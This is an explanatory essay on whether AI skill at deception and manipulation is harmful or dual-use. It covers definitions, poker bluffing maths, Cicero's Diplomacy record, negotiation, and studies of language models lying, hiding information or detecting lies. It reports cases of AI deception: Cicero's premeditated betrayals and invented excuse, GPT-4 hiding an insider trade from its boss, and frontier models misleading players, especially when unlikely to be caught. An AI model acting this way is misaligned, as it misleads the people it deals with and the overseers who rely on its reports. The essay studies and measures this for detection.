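# Is the ability to deceive and manipulate mainly harmful, or dual-use?

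## Deception, manipulation and persuasion: the terms and the question

Deception is intentionally causing someone to accept something false. Manipulation is influencing someone by bypassing or weakening their reasoning. Fraud depends on both, but so do activities that few people object to. Poker players bluff, novelists write convincing liars, and companies send their own staff fake phishing emails to find out who clicks. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now help with all of this. The question is whether to treat that ability as harmful by default or as dual-use, a term from biosecurity and weapons control for an ability that serves both beneficial and harmful ends.

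The label matters because it affects how developers handle the ability. A developer that regards it as harmful has reason to withhold it, by teaching the model to refuse or by trying to train the ability away. If the developer regards it as dual-use, it will keep the ability and control who may ask for it, in what setting, and who must be told. A related question is whether a model can be good at persuasion without being good at manipulation. If it can, a developer could keep the ability to persuade and remove the ability to manipulate.

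### A man selling a car

Persuasion is the broadest of the three terms and covers any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication. Everything a man says to sell a used car is persuasion, including much that the buyer would resent if she found out what he was doing.

A used-car seller starts by giving the buyer a true service report. She can read it, ring the garage and decide that the car is not worth the money. This is rational persuasion, which gives reasons and evidence that the target can examine and reject. Then he tells her that the car has done 60,000 miles, knowing that it has done 140,000. This is lying, which means stating what one believes to be false in order to be believed. He also mentions that the brakes are new, which is true, so that she will think the car has been well cared for and not ask about the failing gearbox. This is paltering, the use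 of true statements to create a false impression. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), describes a closely related case in which a house seller stresses that the house has needed no repairs for ten years, when it will plainly need a lot of them in the next six months.

The buyer hesitates, so the seller invents a rival who is coming at four with cash. That is another lie, but the hurry does most of the work, because it leaves her no time to think or to fetch a mechanic. Finally he asks who will be riding in the back. On hearing about a daughter, he starts to talk about what happens to children in cars less solid than this one. All of it may be accurate. If it works by making the buyer too frightened to go on weighing the price, it is manipulation without a single false statement. (When they come to haggle and he swears that he could not go a penny lower, he is bluffing: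 representing his position as stronger than it is, in a setting where others expect this.)

Developers and researchers sometimes impose a truth constraint on a model, using instructions or training to limit it to accurate claims while it argues for a position. This would rule out the false mileage and the invented rival, but not the cases of the brakes and the frightened parent. That gap may be large. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report on a deceptive computer-game character that misled players through true statements and framing, rather than fabrication, in 95.8 per cent of cases, so fact-checking would have missed nearly all of its deception. This was one system in one game, and the share could be very different elsewhere.

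Writers differ on how broadly to define persuasion. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use it as a broad term covering both rational persuasion and manipulation. Other writers reserve the word for the rational kind. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, prefer the broad sense because a person or model told to change someone's mind will probably mix rational persuasion with manipulation, and there may be no clear line between them. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and also shames the client about his body.

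### Deception, clause by clause

Ordinary definitions of deception rest on what the deceiver believes and intends, and researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs or intentions at all. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues offered a way round the dispute in 2023, with a definition that looks only at behaviour. In the restatement by Starace and colleagues, it comes to this. S deceives T about a proposition if:

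- S intentionally causes T's decision or action;
- T accepts the proposition as true;
- the proposition is false;
- S does not act as though it were true.

S acts "intentionally" to bring about a result if S would have chosen differently had that result been guaranteed whatever S did. The car seller meets this test because he would have had no reason to falsify the mileage for a buyer who was certain to pay his price. Acceptance is also a matter of conduct. The buyer accepts the figure of 60,000 if she pays what a car with that mileage is worth and would have paid less had she seen the true figure. The last clause of the definition excludes honest mistakes. A seller who was himself fooled by a wound-back odometer acts as though the figure were right, so he does not deceive the buyer by repeating it.

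*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies the definition to a small war game. One side is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only that side knows which. It can defend or retreat. The enemy sees this move and then decides whether to attack, which benefits it only against a weak opponent. The first side gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 for making the move that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. Its best policy is always to defend, and the enemy's best reply is to attack only if it sees a retreat. A weak side therefore scores 2 by defending, whereas an honest retreat would draw an attack and score 1. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak side would retreat and score 3, so the bluff meets the test for intention. The other three clauses of the definition also hold: the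 enemy acts as though its opponent were strong, the opponent is weak, and the weak side does not act on the proposition that it is strong.

None of the four conditions mentions harm. The weak side in the war game, a poker player bluffing with a bad hand and the man with the false mileage all satisfy them, so the definition can identify deception without settling whether it is bad.

The intention clause excludes some behavior that looks like deception. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. One time in four, it trades and does not admit it. A definition based only on whether a system's outputs mislead people would count this as deception, but the intention clause excludes it because nothing in the program selects the denial for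 its effect on a listener.

Sahbane and colleagues also show, on a small scale, that removing deception can remove useful abilities with it. They trained players under two safeguards. The first cut the path by which a player's move could affect the other side's decision, so the player gained nothing in training by misleading anyone. The second, called shielding, checked each candidate policy against the definition of deception and rejected those that met it. Both produced honest play in the war game. They then tried a game in which a player sees a hidden number and can score only by influencing someone else's bet on it, usually by helping and occasionally by misleading. With the path cut, the player learned nothing, because helping also requires influence. Shielding kept the honest policy. These are toy games, small enough for a program to check every possible state, and no comparable check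 exists for a language model. But the first safeguard removed teaching along with lying, and a developer who tries to train an ability out of a model has to consider the same risk.

### Manipulation

Philosophers have no similarly accepted definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert Noggle, 2018, substantially revised March 2026) sorts most proposed definitions into three families. Each has trouble with cases that people readily call manipulative.

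On one view, manipulation bypasses reason. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning that the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Framing effects fit this definition well. For example, patients seem more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 per cent of patients survive it than when told that 10 per cent die. But the definition leaves out nagging, since a teenager who pesters a parent for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim, and often succeeds. One could widen the definition to include every non-rational influence, but then graphic warnings about smoking and a clean shirt at a job interview would also count as manipulation.

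On trickery accounts, a manipulator induces a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, misplaced attention or an emotion that the situation does not warrant. The standard example is Iago, who talks Othello into a groundless jealousy. The car seller's talk of accidents also counts as manipulation if the fear he stirs up exceeds the danger. Emotional blackmail is a difficulty for these accounts, because someone who threatens to sulk for a week unless a friend comes to a party may leave that friend with accurate beliefs about what will happen if they refuse.

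Pressure accounts cover cases such as sulking. They treat manipulation as pressure that stops short of force, placing it between rational persuasion and coercion. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient takes a drug he is not convinced he needs because his doctor would be upset if he refused. But Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring anyone when he leaves a handkerchief where Othello will draw the wrong conclusion from it. Most of these writers claim only that pressure is one way of manipulating. Noggle has tried to unite trickery and pressure by treating both as ways of inducing a mistake, either a faulty mental state or a weak-willed choice, but it is not clear that all pressure works through weakness of will.

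*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds the trickery account helpful for people who use a model to run scams, but much less so where the model itself does the manipulating, because the account depends on an intention to trick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out notifications and layouts and keeps whatever holds users' attention. It may settle on tactics that anyone would call manipulative in a human designer, even though nobody meant it to. Michael Klenk replaces intent with carelessness, calling an influence manipulative if it is exerted without regard to whether it shows the target any reasons. Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens someone's reasoning also lets the term apply to a model, whatever one thinks about the model's inner life.

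El-Sayed and colleagues and Jones and Bergen classify all deception as manipulative. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, argues that the two merely overlap. For example, a man in a foul mood, asked whether a street leads to the market, snaps "No clue!" although he knows. He has lied, but he has given no thought to how the passer-by's mind works, and it seems odd to say that he manipulated her. Manipulation can also conceal nothing, as when a mother says to her daughter, over something trivial, "how can you do this to me?" and the daughter sees exactly what is going on but gives in anyway. Cohen argues that manipulation can even hide its purpose without deceiving anyone. Nicole asks a neighbour who has had a stroke to build her a shelf. She does need a shelf, but she asks him in order to restore his pride in his carpentry. Cohen doesn't count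 this as deception, because neighbours don't owe each other an account of their motives.

Cohen's explanation is that deception feeds false material into someone's judgement, while manipulation interferes with the way the judgement works. Lying about the car's mileage takes no insight into the buyer, since any false number will mislead her once she believes it. Mentioning the new brakes takes more, because the seller has to foresee what she will infer from them and what she will then forget to ask. So, surprisingly, the paltering may well be more manipulative than the lie. Cohen allows that the case of the grumpy man is strongly suggestive but not a proof, and it could hardly be one without an agreed definition of manipulation. But if he is right, a moral verdict on deception does not carry over to manipulation, and a model that never deceives could still manipulate.

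### Three things "harmful by default" can mean

"Mainly harmful" can mean that most use of the ability does harm. Testing that claim would require records of what people ask models to do, weighted by how much damage follows. A raw count would mislead because one successful fraud can do more harm than many requests for fiction. The count would also have to include welcome persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues note that consumers willingly sign up for it in weight management and educational coaching.

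It can also be a moral claim, that using the ability is wrong unless something justifies it. People argue for or against that claim from principles and cases, and no record of how the ability is used could settle it. Sissela Bok, in *Lying: Moral Choice in Public and Private Life* (1978), defends a presumption against lying, under which a lie needs a justification but a true statement ordinarily does not. She holds that anyone tempted to lie should first look for a truthful way to achieve the same end. Sunstein similarly holds that lies and deception are generally wrong but sometimes acceptable. He thinks a householder may lie to an armed thief about where the money is. He also recalls his mother telling his father, who had about a year to live, that the doctors had found nothing serious, and he does not know whether she was wrong.

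Manipulation, too, is usually considered wrong unless justified, but "wrong unless justified" covers two different situations. Suppose an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On one reading, the manipulation is still wrong but the lives saved outweigh the wrong, and the interrogator should have used an honest method if one was available. On another, the circumstances cancel the presumption against manipulation, so the interrogator does nothing wrong. Marcia Baron combines the two, holding that some manipulation is not wrong at all and that the rest is wrong to a degree that other considerations can outweigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes playing on an audience's emotions in drama and misdirection in games as harmless. The difference matters for AI because a developer should keep looking for an honest substitute if a legitimate use only outweighs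 a wrong, but doesn't need one if the setting cancels the presumption.

Some philosophers reject the presumption. In a 2025 book, Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because people constantly use non-rational influence to calm each other's insecurities and smooth over awkwardness. Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. Those who accept a presumption seldom base it on harm alone, because manipulation can seem wrong even when it benefits its target. Evidence that manipulation has good or bad consequences on average would therefore not settle the moral claim.

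The remaining meaning is strategic: the ability helps attackers more than defenders, or is offence-skewed. Evidence for this has to be comparative, for example by giving the same model to fraudsters and to the people trying to stop them and seeing whose results improve more. Starace and colleagues argue that defenders need deceptive systems to study, much as vaccine researchers need viruses, and that restricting the research would leave the field without ways of detecting deception. They also say that methods built for games transfer directly to fraud. Neither point shows which side gains more.

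Their model is the system of biosafety levels for laboratories, which sets precautions by what a pathogen can do, not by what the researcher intends. The comparison shows that something can be both "dual-use" and "harmful by default". A dangerous virus is dual-use, but it is still kept under strict containment. Likewise, an ability can have excellent uses and still be offence-skewed.

### When the definition decides the answer

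*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study from Google DeepMind, defines manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion and uses "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably. The definition also names a process, the subversion of the target's reasoning, and it is a reasonable way to mark out the subject for a study of harm. It would be misleading as a premise in an argument about dual-use, because it makes manipulation harmful by definition and implies nothing about whether the underlying ability is mainly harmful. A model that can frighten a buyer out of thinking can presumably also write a scene in a novel where a salesman does so, but the definition counts only the first use of that skill as manipulation.

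A definition can also make manipulation dual-use without any evidence, as when some evolutionary psychologists use the word more or less as a synonym for influence. Sunstein proposes defining manipulation before judging it, and most philosophers likewise avoid defining it as wrong. This takes some discipline, because in ordinary speech the word implies wrongdoing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many ethicists regard manipulation as intrinsically harmful because they think manipulated people are not in control of their own behaviour. This is a substantive claim about how manipulation works, and Sarah Buss disputes it, arguing that a manipulated person still makes her own choice.

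### What a model can do, what it does, and what works

Much of the evidence about AI and influence measures one of three things, and arguments go wrong when they treat evidence of one as evidence of another. Capability is what a model can do when someone asks it to or trains it to. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical version of this idea, in which a system can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Propensity is how often the model does it under given conditions. Efficacy is how far an attempt changes what people believe or do. A model may be able to deceive but never do it, or may try often without convincing anyone.

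Shkolnikov reviews experiments showing that a model's capability to deceive differs from its propensity to do so. Newer language models showed more capability than older ones, doing much better on tests in which the prompt supplied a goal that only deceiving could achieve. In another experiment GPT-4, playing an investment manager, received an insider tip, traded on it and then concealed the reason from its fictional boss. How often it made the trade depended heavily on whether the instructions encouraged or discouraged such conduct, so the rate measures its propensity under those instructions. Shkolnikov adds that when a person uses a model to write a fraudulent letter, the deceptive aim belongs to the person. Training a model to refuse such requests lowers its propensity but may leave its capability unchanged.

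Efficacy is also different from harm. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Rational advice to give a child a nutritious meal can harm the child if they have an allergy that nobody knew about, and a manipulative appeal that fails is still an attempt to bypass someone's judgement.

Whether persuasion and manipulation can be separated in a model depends partly on how these three quantities relate, and researchers start from different assumptions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which it says is less likely to succeed at persuasion. If so, removing manipulation would reduce efficacy. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) holds that deception draws on different skills from persuasion, namely spotting what the target cannot check and keeping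 a false story consistent. On that view, a model might lack those skills and still argue very well. Neither assumption is a research finding. Testing them would mean removing the manipulation from a capable model's arguments and measuring how many people it still convinces.

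## Poker and Diplomacy: deceiving within the rules of a game

Deception is easiest to defend in games. Poker players expect their opponents to bluff, and a player who never bluffs will usually lose to one who does. Games also have fixed rules, scores and complete records, so researchers can measure deception in them more precisely than in ordinary conversation.

### Why good poker includes bluffing

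Suppose Ann and Ben are playing for a pot of P chips, and only Ann knows whether her hand beats Ben's or loses to it. She can bet another b chips. If she does, Ben must either call, which means matching the bet and comparing hands, or fold and give her the pot.

If Ann bets only with winning hands, Ben can fold whenever she bets, and her good hands never earn more than the pot. If she bluffs too often, he can profit by calling every time. Her best policy lies at the point where Ben does equally well either way. Let x be the share of her bets that are bluffs. When Ben calls, he wins P + b against a bluff and loses b against a good hand, so calling earns him on average

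x(P + b) − (1 − x)b.

Folding earns him nothing. Calling and folding are equally good when x = b/(P + 2b).

Ben also has to decide how often to call. When Ann bluffs, she wins P chips if he folds and loses b chips if he calls. If he calls with probability c, her average gain from bluffing is (1 − c)P − cb, which is zero when c = P/(P + b). If he called less often, she could profit by bluffing with every bad hand, and if he called more often, she could stop bluffing and make more from her good hands. For a bet the size of the pot, a third of Ann's bets should be bluffs and Ben should call half the time.

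At these frequencies Ann's bluffs earn nothing in themselves. They pay because they make Ben call her good hands.

In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn solved a version of poker small enough to check the formulas by hand. Two players each put in one chip and take one card from a deck containing a jack, a queen and a king. The pot is 2 and the only permitted bet is 1, so the formulas predict that one bet in four will be a bluff and that the opponent will call two bluffs in three. One optimal strategy for the first player is to bet with every king, with one jack in three, and never with a queen. Kings and jacks turn up equally often, so the player bets with three kings for each jack, and one bet in four is a bluff. The second player always calls with a king, never with a jack, and one time in three with a queen. A player bluffing with the jack faces a queen or a king equally often, so the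 opponent calls (1/3 + 1)/2, or two thirds, of the bluffs.

Now suppose that Ben knows Ann's strategy. He holds the queen, she bets, and he reckons that the chance of a jack is one in four. He is right. If he folds and she did have the jack, he has lost a pot he could have won, but he was not mistaken about the odds. The bluff hides her card without misleading him on average. It still meets the behavioural definition of deception, but Ann could publish her strategy and lose nothing by it, whereas a car seller could not announce that he winds back one odometer in four and go on charging the same prices. (The defence is weaker at a real table, where few players know each other's frequencies and strong players profit from beginners who guess them wrong.)

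A program can learn to bluff without instruction because the pay-offs in poker reward bluffing. Pluribus, a poker program that Meta and Carnegie Mellon University presented in 2019, learned by playing against copies of itself. Nobody taught it to bluff, but *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) reports that it bluffed human players into folding. A version that couldn't bluff would be easy to beat. This kind of bluffing requires choosing how often to bluff, but no words or insight into anyone's weaknesses, so it would be of little use to a fraudster.

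### Cicero's promises

Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe just before the First World War, depends far more than poker on what people say. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, the territories that serve as points, and a player wins by holding 18 of them. Each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs, then reveal their orders simultaneously. Agreements are not binding. Players need allies to make progress, but often desert them in the end because only one player can win. Everyone knows this, so a lie is as much within the rules as a bluff in poker. But nobody has worked out how often a player should make false promises, and a liar usually gains because the listener trusts a promise more than it deserves.

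In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a program that played the full game of Diplomacy against people and negotiated in English. In an online league it scored more than twice the human average. Cicero combined a planner with a language model. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the planner first chose a set of moves and the language model then wrote messages conditioned on them. If the plan for France sent a fleet to Portugal, the messages were supposed to reflect that. Meta also trained the language model on a "truthful" subset of human games. It described the result as "largely honest and helpful" and said that Cicero would never intentionally backstab an ally.

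Park and colleagues went through Cicero's game transcripts and disagreed. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England to defend the North Sea against any invader, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they could attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated, because Cicero planned to betray England before it made the promise. Cicero also agreed on a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England together. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression pact with Russia and told the puzzled human player that it had expected Russia to strike first. After its servers failed for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

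The design explains some of this. Each message was supposed to match the current plan, but the planner could choose differently a turn later, so a promise that was accurate in spring could be broken by autumn. The claim about a girlfriend was unrelated to any move, so a safeguard that tied messages to moves would not have caught it. The North Sea promise is harder to excuse. Still, Park and colleagues picked out examples and did not count how often such cases occurred. Their examples are enough to refute "never", but not to test "largely", which depends on the rate.

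Wongkamjan and colleagues measured the rates in 24 games, each with two to four humans and with Cicero in the other seats. They told the humans beforehand that they would face a machine. Cicero won 20 of the games. Before each round of talks, the humans entered the moves they were planning, and the researchers logged Cicero's plans. A parser then translated the English messages into the moves players had promised or proposed. The researchers could then compare what players planned, said and finally did.

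They defined a commitment as broken when player i tells player j that i will make move a, but a is not in F(i), the set of i's final orders (a ∉ F(i)). They defined persuasion as i suggesting move a to j, who then makes it (a ∈ F(j)) although it was not in I(j), the set of moves j planned before the talks (a ∉ I(j)). Neither definition refers to anyone's beliefs, so a player who drops a promised move to meet a sudden attack, without telling the partner, counts as having broken a commitment even if the promise was sincere.

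| Sender and recipient | Messages that broke a commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to humans | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Humans to humans | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Humans to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Per message, then, Cicero broke commitments to humans about half as often as humans broke commitments to each other. This is only weak support for Meta. The detector's precision was 0.51, so about half of the messages it flagged contained no broken commitment, and it missed almost three in ten of the real ones. It flagged only 35 messages between humans, so a slight difference in how well the parser handled human and machine English could change the comparison. Cicero also sent about 205 messages per seat, against 107 for humans, so the totals per player per game were nearly equal, at about 1.3 flagged messages for Cicero and 1.4 for a human.

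The measurement of persuasion was more reliable, with a precision of 0.81. Humans and Cicero each tried to persuade in about 8 per cent of their messages, but humans succeeded with each other twice as often as Cicero did with them. Distrust of a machine, rather than Cicero's honesty, could explain much of the gap. The players knew that a machine was playing, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which opponents were Cicero. They suspected that 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of those from other humans.

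Cicero persuaded poorly but won often through its tactics. In 180 further games, Cicero played all seven powers, and the researchers let three of them send messages. The messages were either ordinary English, only the content about moves, or random messages from old games. The best condition, sending only the content about moves, added about 0.2 supply centres, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, starting as France, the strongest power, instead of Russia, a middling one, added 2.8. Cicero's games are therefore poor evidence about how useful a talent for deception is.

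Talk may matter more among humans. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label the messages in human games with eight tactics, such as discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport and apologising. Use of each tactic correlated modestly (about 0.13 to 0.24) with larger yearly gains in supply centres. This may be because players with good prospects find more people willing to talk to them. Lying is not among the eight tactics, so the result is stronger evidence that negotiation helps than that deception does.

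### Language models as players

Cicero needed special training on human games, but by 2025 general-purpose language models could play Diplomacy without any. They used software that Duffy, Paech and colleagues built to describe the board in text (*Democratizing Diplomacy*, 2025). The researchers had a model judge extract the promises that four language models made in eight games each and check them against the orders that followed. The share of promises broken ranged from 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51 per cent for Kimi K2. The models mostly kept promises to stay out of each other's way, but broke most of their promises to support a partner's units or join an attack.

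These figures do not show that newer models are less honest than Cicero, because they are shares of promises, while Cicero's 0.76 per cent is a share of all messages, many of which contain no promise. Some of the broken promises may also be mistakes. The judge counted it as a betrayal when a model failed to act, and the game engine rejected 6 to 14 per cent of the orders in the main benchmark as invalid.

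Duffy and colleagues also staged a crisis in which every other power was hostile to Turkey. They told the model playing Turkey to persuade the others by a particular method. Lies and sincere apologies worked noticeably better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Mistral Small played all the targets, so the result may be specific to that model.

A larger experiment suggests otherwise. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, two AI assistants negotiate a meeting time for their users. When the first assistant negotiated fairly, it got its preferred slot in 2.7 per cent of runs. When told to persuade, it got the slot in 36.3 per cent, but nearly as many runs ended with no meeting, often because it turned down a compromise. When told to deceive, it got the slot in 69.7 per cent, and only 13.4 per cent ended with no meeting. Threats won the slot about half the time, but 44.7 per cent of those runs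 ended with no meeting. Deception was the most effective method here, and unlike a bluff in poker, it had no agreed rules permitting it.

The same experiments bear on whether a model can persuade without deceiving. Where one agent needed another's approval, 57 per cent of the conversations in the persuasion condition contained a false claim, although the instructions forbade it. Leaving those conversations out barely changed the measured effect, so the honest attempts seem to have worked about as well as the rest. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to remove deception and keep persuasion. The comparison is not clean, because the models themselves determined which conversations stayed honest.

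All these agents had instructions to influence someone, or were playing a game famous for treachery. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when neither is true. Four players must spread themselves over four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth 2 points to a player alone in the room and less to players who share it. A player in the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. One player knows which room that is, and the others do not know that anyone has been told. The informed player can get the maximum score either by keeping quiet or by warning everyone and arranging to take a food room alone.

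Eight frontier models each took the informed role in 49 runs, and they behaved deceptively in 73 per cent of all runs. The rate ranged from 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 per cent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly enough to include silence, and most of Grok's deceptive runs involved staying silent or going along with a bad plan. The two Claude models usually proposed the death room to another player, which is worse.

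When the researchers told all four players that one of them knew the answer, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. When they instead told the informed player that the room was permanently fatal, only one model changed much. The models seem to have responded more to the risk of exposure than to the harm, although the first change also let the other players ask who knew, which makes silence harder to keep up. In the original version, the uninformed players were worse off than Ben with his queen, because he knows that Ann may be bluffing and how often, while they had no reason to suspect that anyone was hiding anything.

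Casey and colleagues also reduced the rate of deception in an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B. The rate fell to zero when they adjusted the model's internal activations in a direction associated with honesty, and to 6 per cent when they trained it to stay honest under adversarial pressure. Both results concern the model's propensity to deceive, not its ability to do so.

### Does skill at hiding carry over?

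Starace and colleagues claim that methods built for games transfer directly to fraud. Anyone who can train a model to win at cards can presumably use the same technique with a different reward. Their claim does not address whether the skill a model learns in a game is useful elsewhere, which hidden-role games are a good way to test. In Werewolf, for example, two werewolves know each other, but the villagers do not know who they are. The werewolves kill someone each night, and each day the survivors talk and vote to execute a suspect. The villagers have to find the werewolves while the werewolves try to pass as innocent, so a model that trains in both roles practises detection as well as deception.

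He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three such games. It first imitated the turns of stronger models in games that they had won. Then it learned by reinforcement, with winning or losing as the main reward, against one fixed opponent, Gemma-3-27B. The researchers tested it on those games and three new ones, and also against a model that it had never met in training. These are its win rates over all six games:

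| Task and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden players, training opponent | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Finding hidden players, new opponent | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Staying hidden, training opponent | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Staying hidden, new opponent | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Reinforcement learning made the model much better at finding hidden players against every opponent, but it improved the model's own hiding only against Gemma. A plausible reason is that votes and contradictions can expose any hidden player, whereas a good disguise depends on what a particular opponent fails to check.

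This is good news about detection, but it does not show that deceptive skill fails to transfer. Imitation had already raised the win rate for hiding from the new opponent from 26.7 to 37.5 per cent. He and colleagues suggest that learning deception that works more widely may require training against a varied pool of opponents. No humans played in these experiments. The skill was also fragile. At its best checkpoint, the model won 52 of 60 games as a spy in Resistance, a game it had not trained on, but after 60 more training updates it won 27.

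A style of deceiving did carry over. During reinforcement, the share of hidden players' speeches containing known falsehoods fell from 13 to 8 per cent, while the share accusing players they knew to be innocent rose from 22 to 34 per cent. Players can use the record of a game to expose a false statement of fact, but seldom to refute a suspicion. The researchers then tested the model outside the game, in conversations where an assistant has a reason to conceal bad news. Between the end of imitation and the end of reinforcement, outright falsehoods fell from 47 to 31 per cent of conversations, while partial lies, such as evasion and concealment, rose from 27 to 45 per cent. The share of truthful answers did not change significantly, but a developer who counted only false statements would have recorded an improvement in honesty.

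Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained the component skills separately. In one task, the model read a partial game of Werewolf and was rewarded for correctly naming the wolves. All five models improved, by 9 to 21 percentage points. In another, the model played an ally of the werewolf and was rewarded for drawing the others' votes to someone else. Gains on this task ranged from 2 to 29 points across models. The models improved more evenly, by 11 to 21 points, at swaying a group's decision on whether to approve a team. Developers can therefore train a model to read people without rewarding it for misleading them, at least in games.

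The two abilities also work together. Zhang and colleagues prompted untrained models playing on the villagers' side, where players have every reason to argue for the truth. Qwen3-4B won 21 per cent of games with no special prompt, 12 per cent when told to plan how to influence the others, and 34 per cent when also told to work out who the wolves were. Persuading others without an accurate idea of who the wolves are only gets innocent players voted out faster. The other models did not show this drop, but they all did best with both sets of instructions.

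### Catching liars

People who play these games are poor at spotting lies. In the 24 games against Cicero, people marked 45 of their messages to one another as lies, and the recipients identified five. Suspicion can also hurt players. In Four Bridges, players who challenged an honest warning went into the death room twice as often as those who accepted it.

Language models do somewhat better than chance at identifying which other models are playing a deceptive role. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five model judges to tell ordinary wolves from ordinary villagers by a single utterance, using 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played between language models. The judges were right between 61 and 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of the clues are weak. For example, wolves appeared to use more emotional language, but the effect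 came almost entirely from one Chinese word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". The researchers also did not check which statements were false. Because a wolf can tell the truth and a villager can be wrong, the judges were detecting how wolves talk, which may or may not help to detect lies elsewhere.

Better detectors probably need to look at what the speaker stands to gain. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built one for Diplomacy out of Cicero's own value function, the part that estimates how well a set of moves will turn out for each player. Suppose player j proposes that i make move p and promises to make move q in return. Let a be what i would otherwise have done, and t a treacherous move that j might make instead of q. Writing u(i; p, q) for the value to i when i plays p and j plays q, the detector computes three quantities:

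- the bait, u(i; p, q) − u(i; a, q), which is what i gains by accepting if j is sincere;
- the switch, u(i; p, q) − u(i; p, t), which is what i loses if j turns out to be lying;
- the edge, u(j; p, t) − u(j; a, t), which is what a treacherous j gains from i's acceptance.

A classifier combines these with the wording of the message. On 1,000 messages between humans, 80 of them lies, it flagged 20 and was right about 19. A general-purpose language model flagged 45.5 per cent of the same messages, and fewer than one in ten of those were lies. The classifier missed the other 61 lies, most of which contained no concrete proposal for it to evaluate, as when someone feigns friendship. Its precision also fell, to 0.73, on a larger collection of games that included Cicero as a player. *AVCORP* (2026) provides training material for detectors of the wider range of tactics. It contains utterances from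 Avalon, another hidden-role game, and pairs labels for the type of deception with reasoning about what each player believes.

The Diplomacy detector is a clear case of dual use, because a program that lied while playing to win made it possible to catch human liars. The detector's developers acknowledge that work like theirs may also make future systems better at hiding deception. For instance, a designer could reward a player for lies that the detector misses.

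## Negotiation: hiding, bluffing and lying about one's limits

People expect some bluffing when they bargain, but no written rule sets how much is acceptable. Each side has a limit, the worst price it would accept, and gains if the other side thinks this limit is tighter than it is. A buyer can keep quiet about her limit, make a low offer, swear that she cannot go higher, or invent a cheaper quote from another seller. Few people object to silence or a low offer, but most would call the invented quote dishonest.

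### Why bargainers misstate their limits

In 1983 the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple form of haggling, the sealed-bid double auction. An item is worth v to a buyer and costs a seller c to supply. Each knows only their own number and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both write down a price. If the buyer's offer b is at least as high as the seller's ask s, they trade at the midpoint, (b + s)/2. Otherwise there is no trade.

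If the buyer and seller both wrote their true limits, every worthwhile trade would happen. But a buyer who writes her true limit, v, makes less money than she could, because a slightly lower offer would lower the price of nearly every trade she makes and lose her only a few trades that were barely worth making. Shading means writing a number less favourable to the other side than one's true limit.

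In one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4. The buyer's half is easy to check. The seller's asks are spread evenly from 1/4 upwards. If the buyer raises her offer b by a tiny amount e, she picks up some new trades, each worth v − b to her, with a probability proportional to e. She also pays e/2 more in the trades she would have made anyway, whose probability is proportional to b − 1/4. Gain and cost balance when

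v − b = (b − 1/4)/2,

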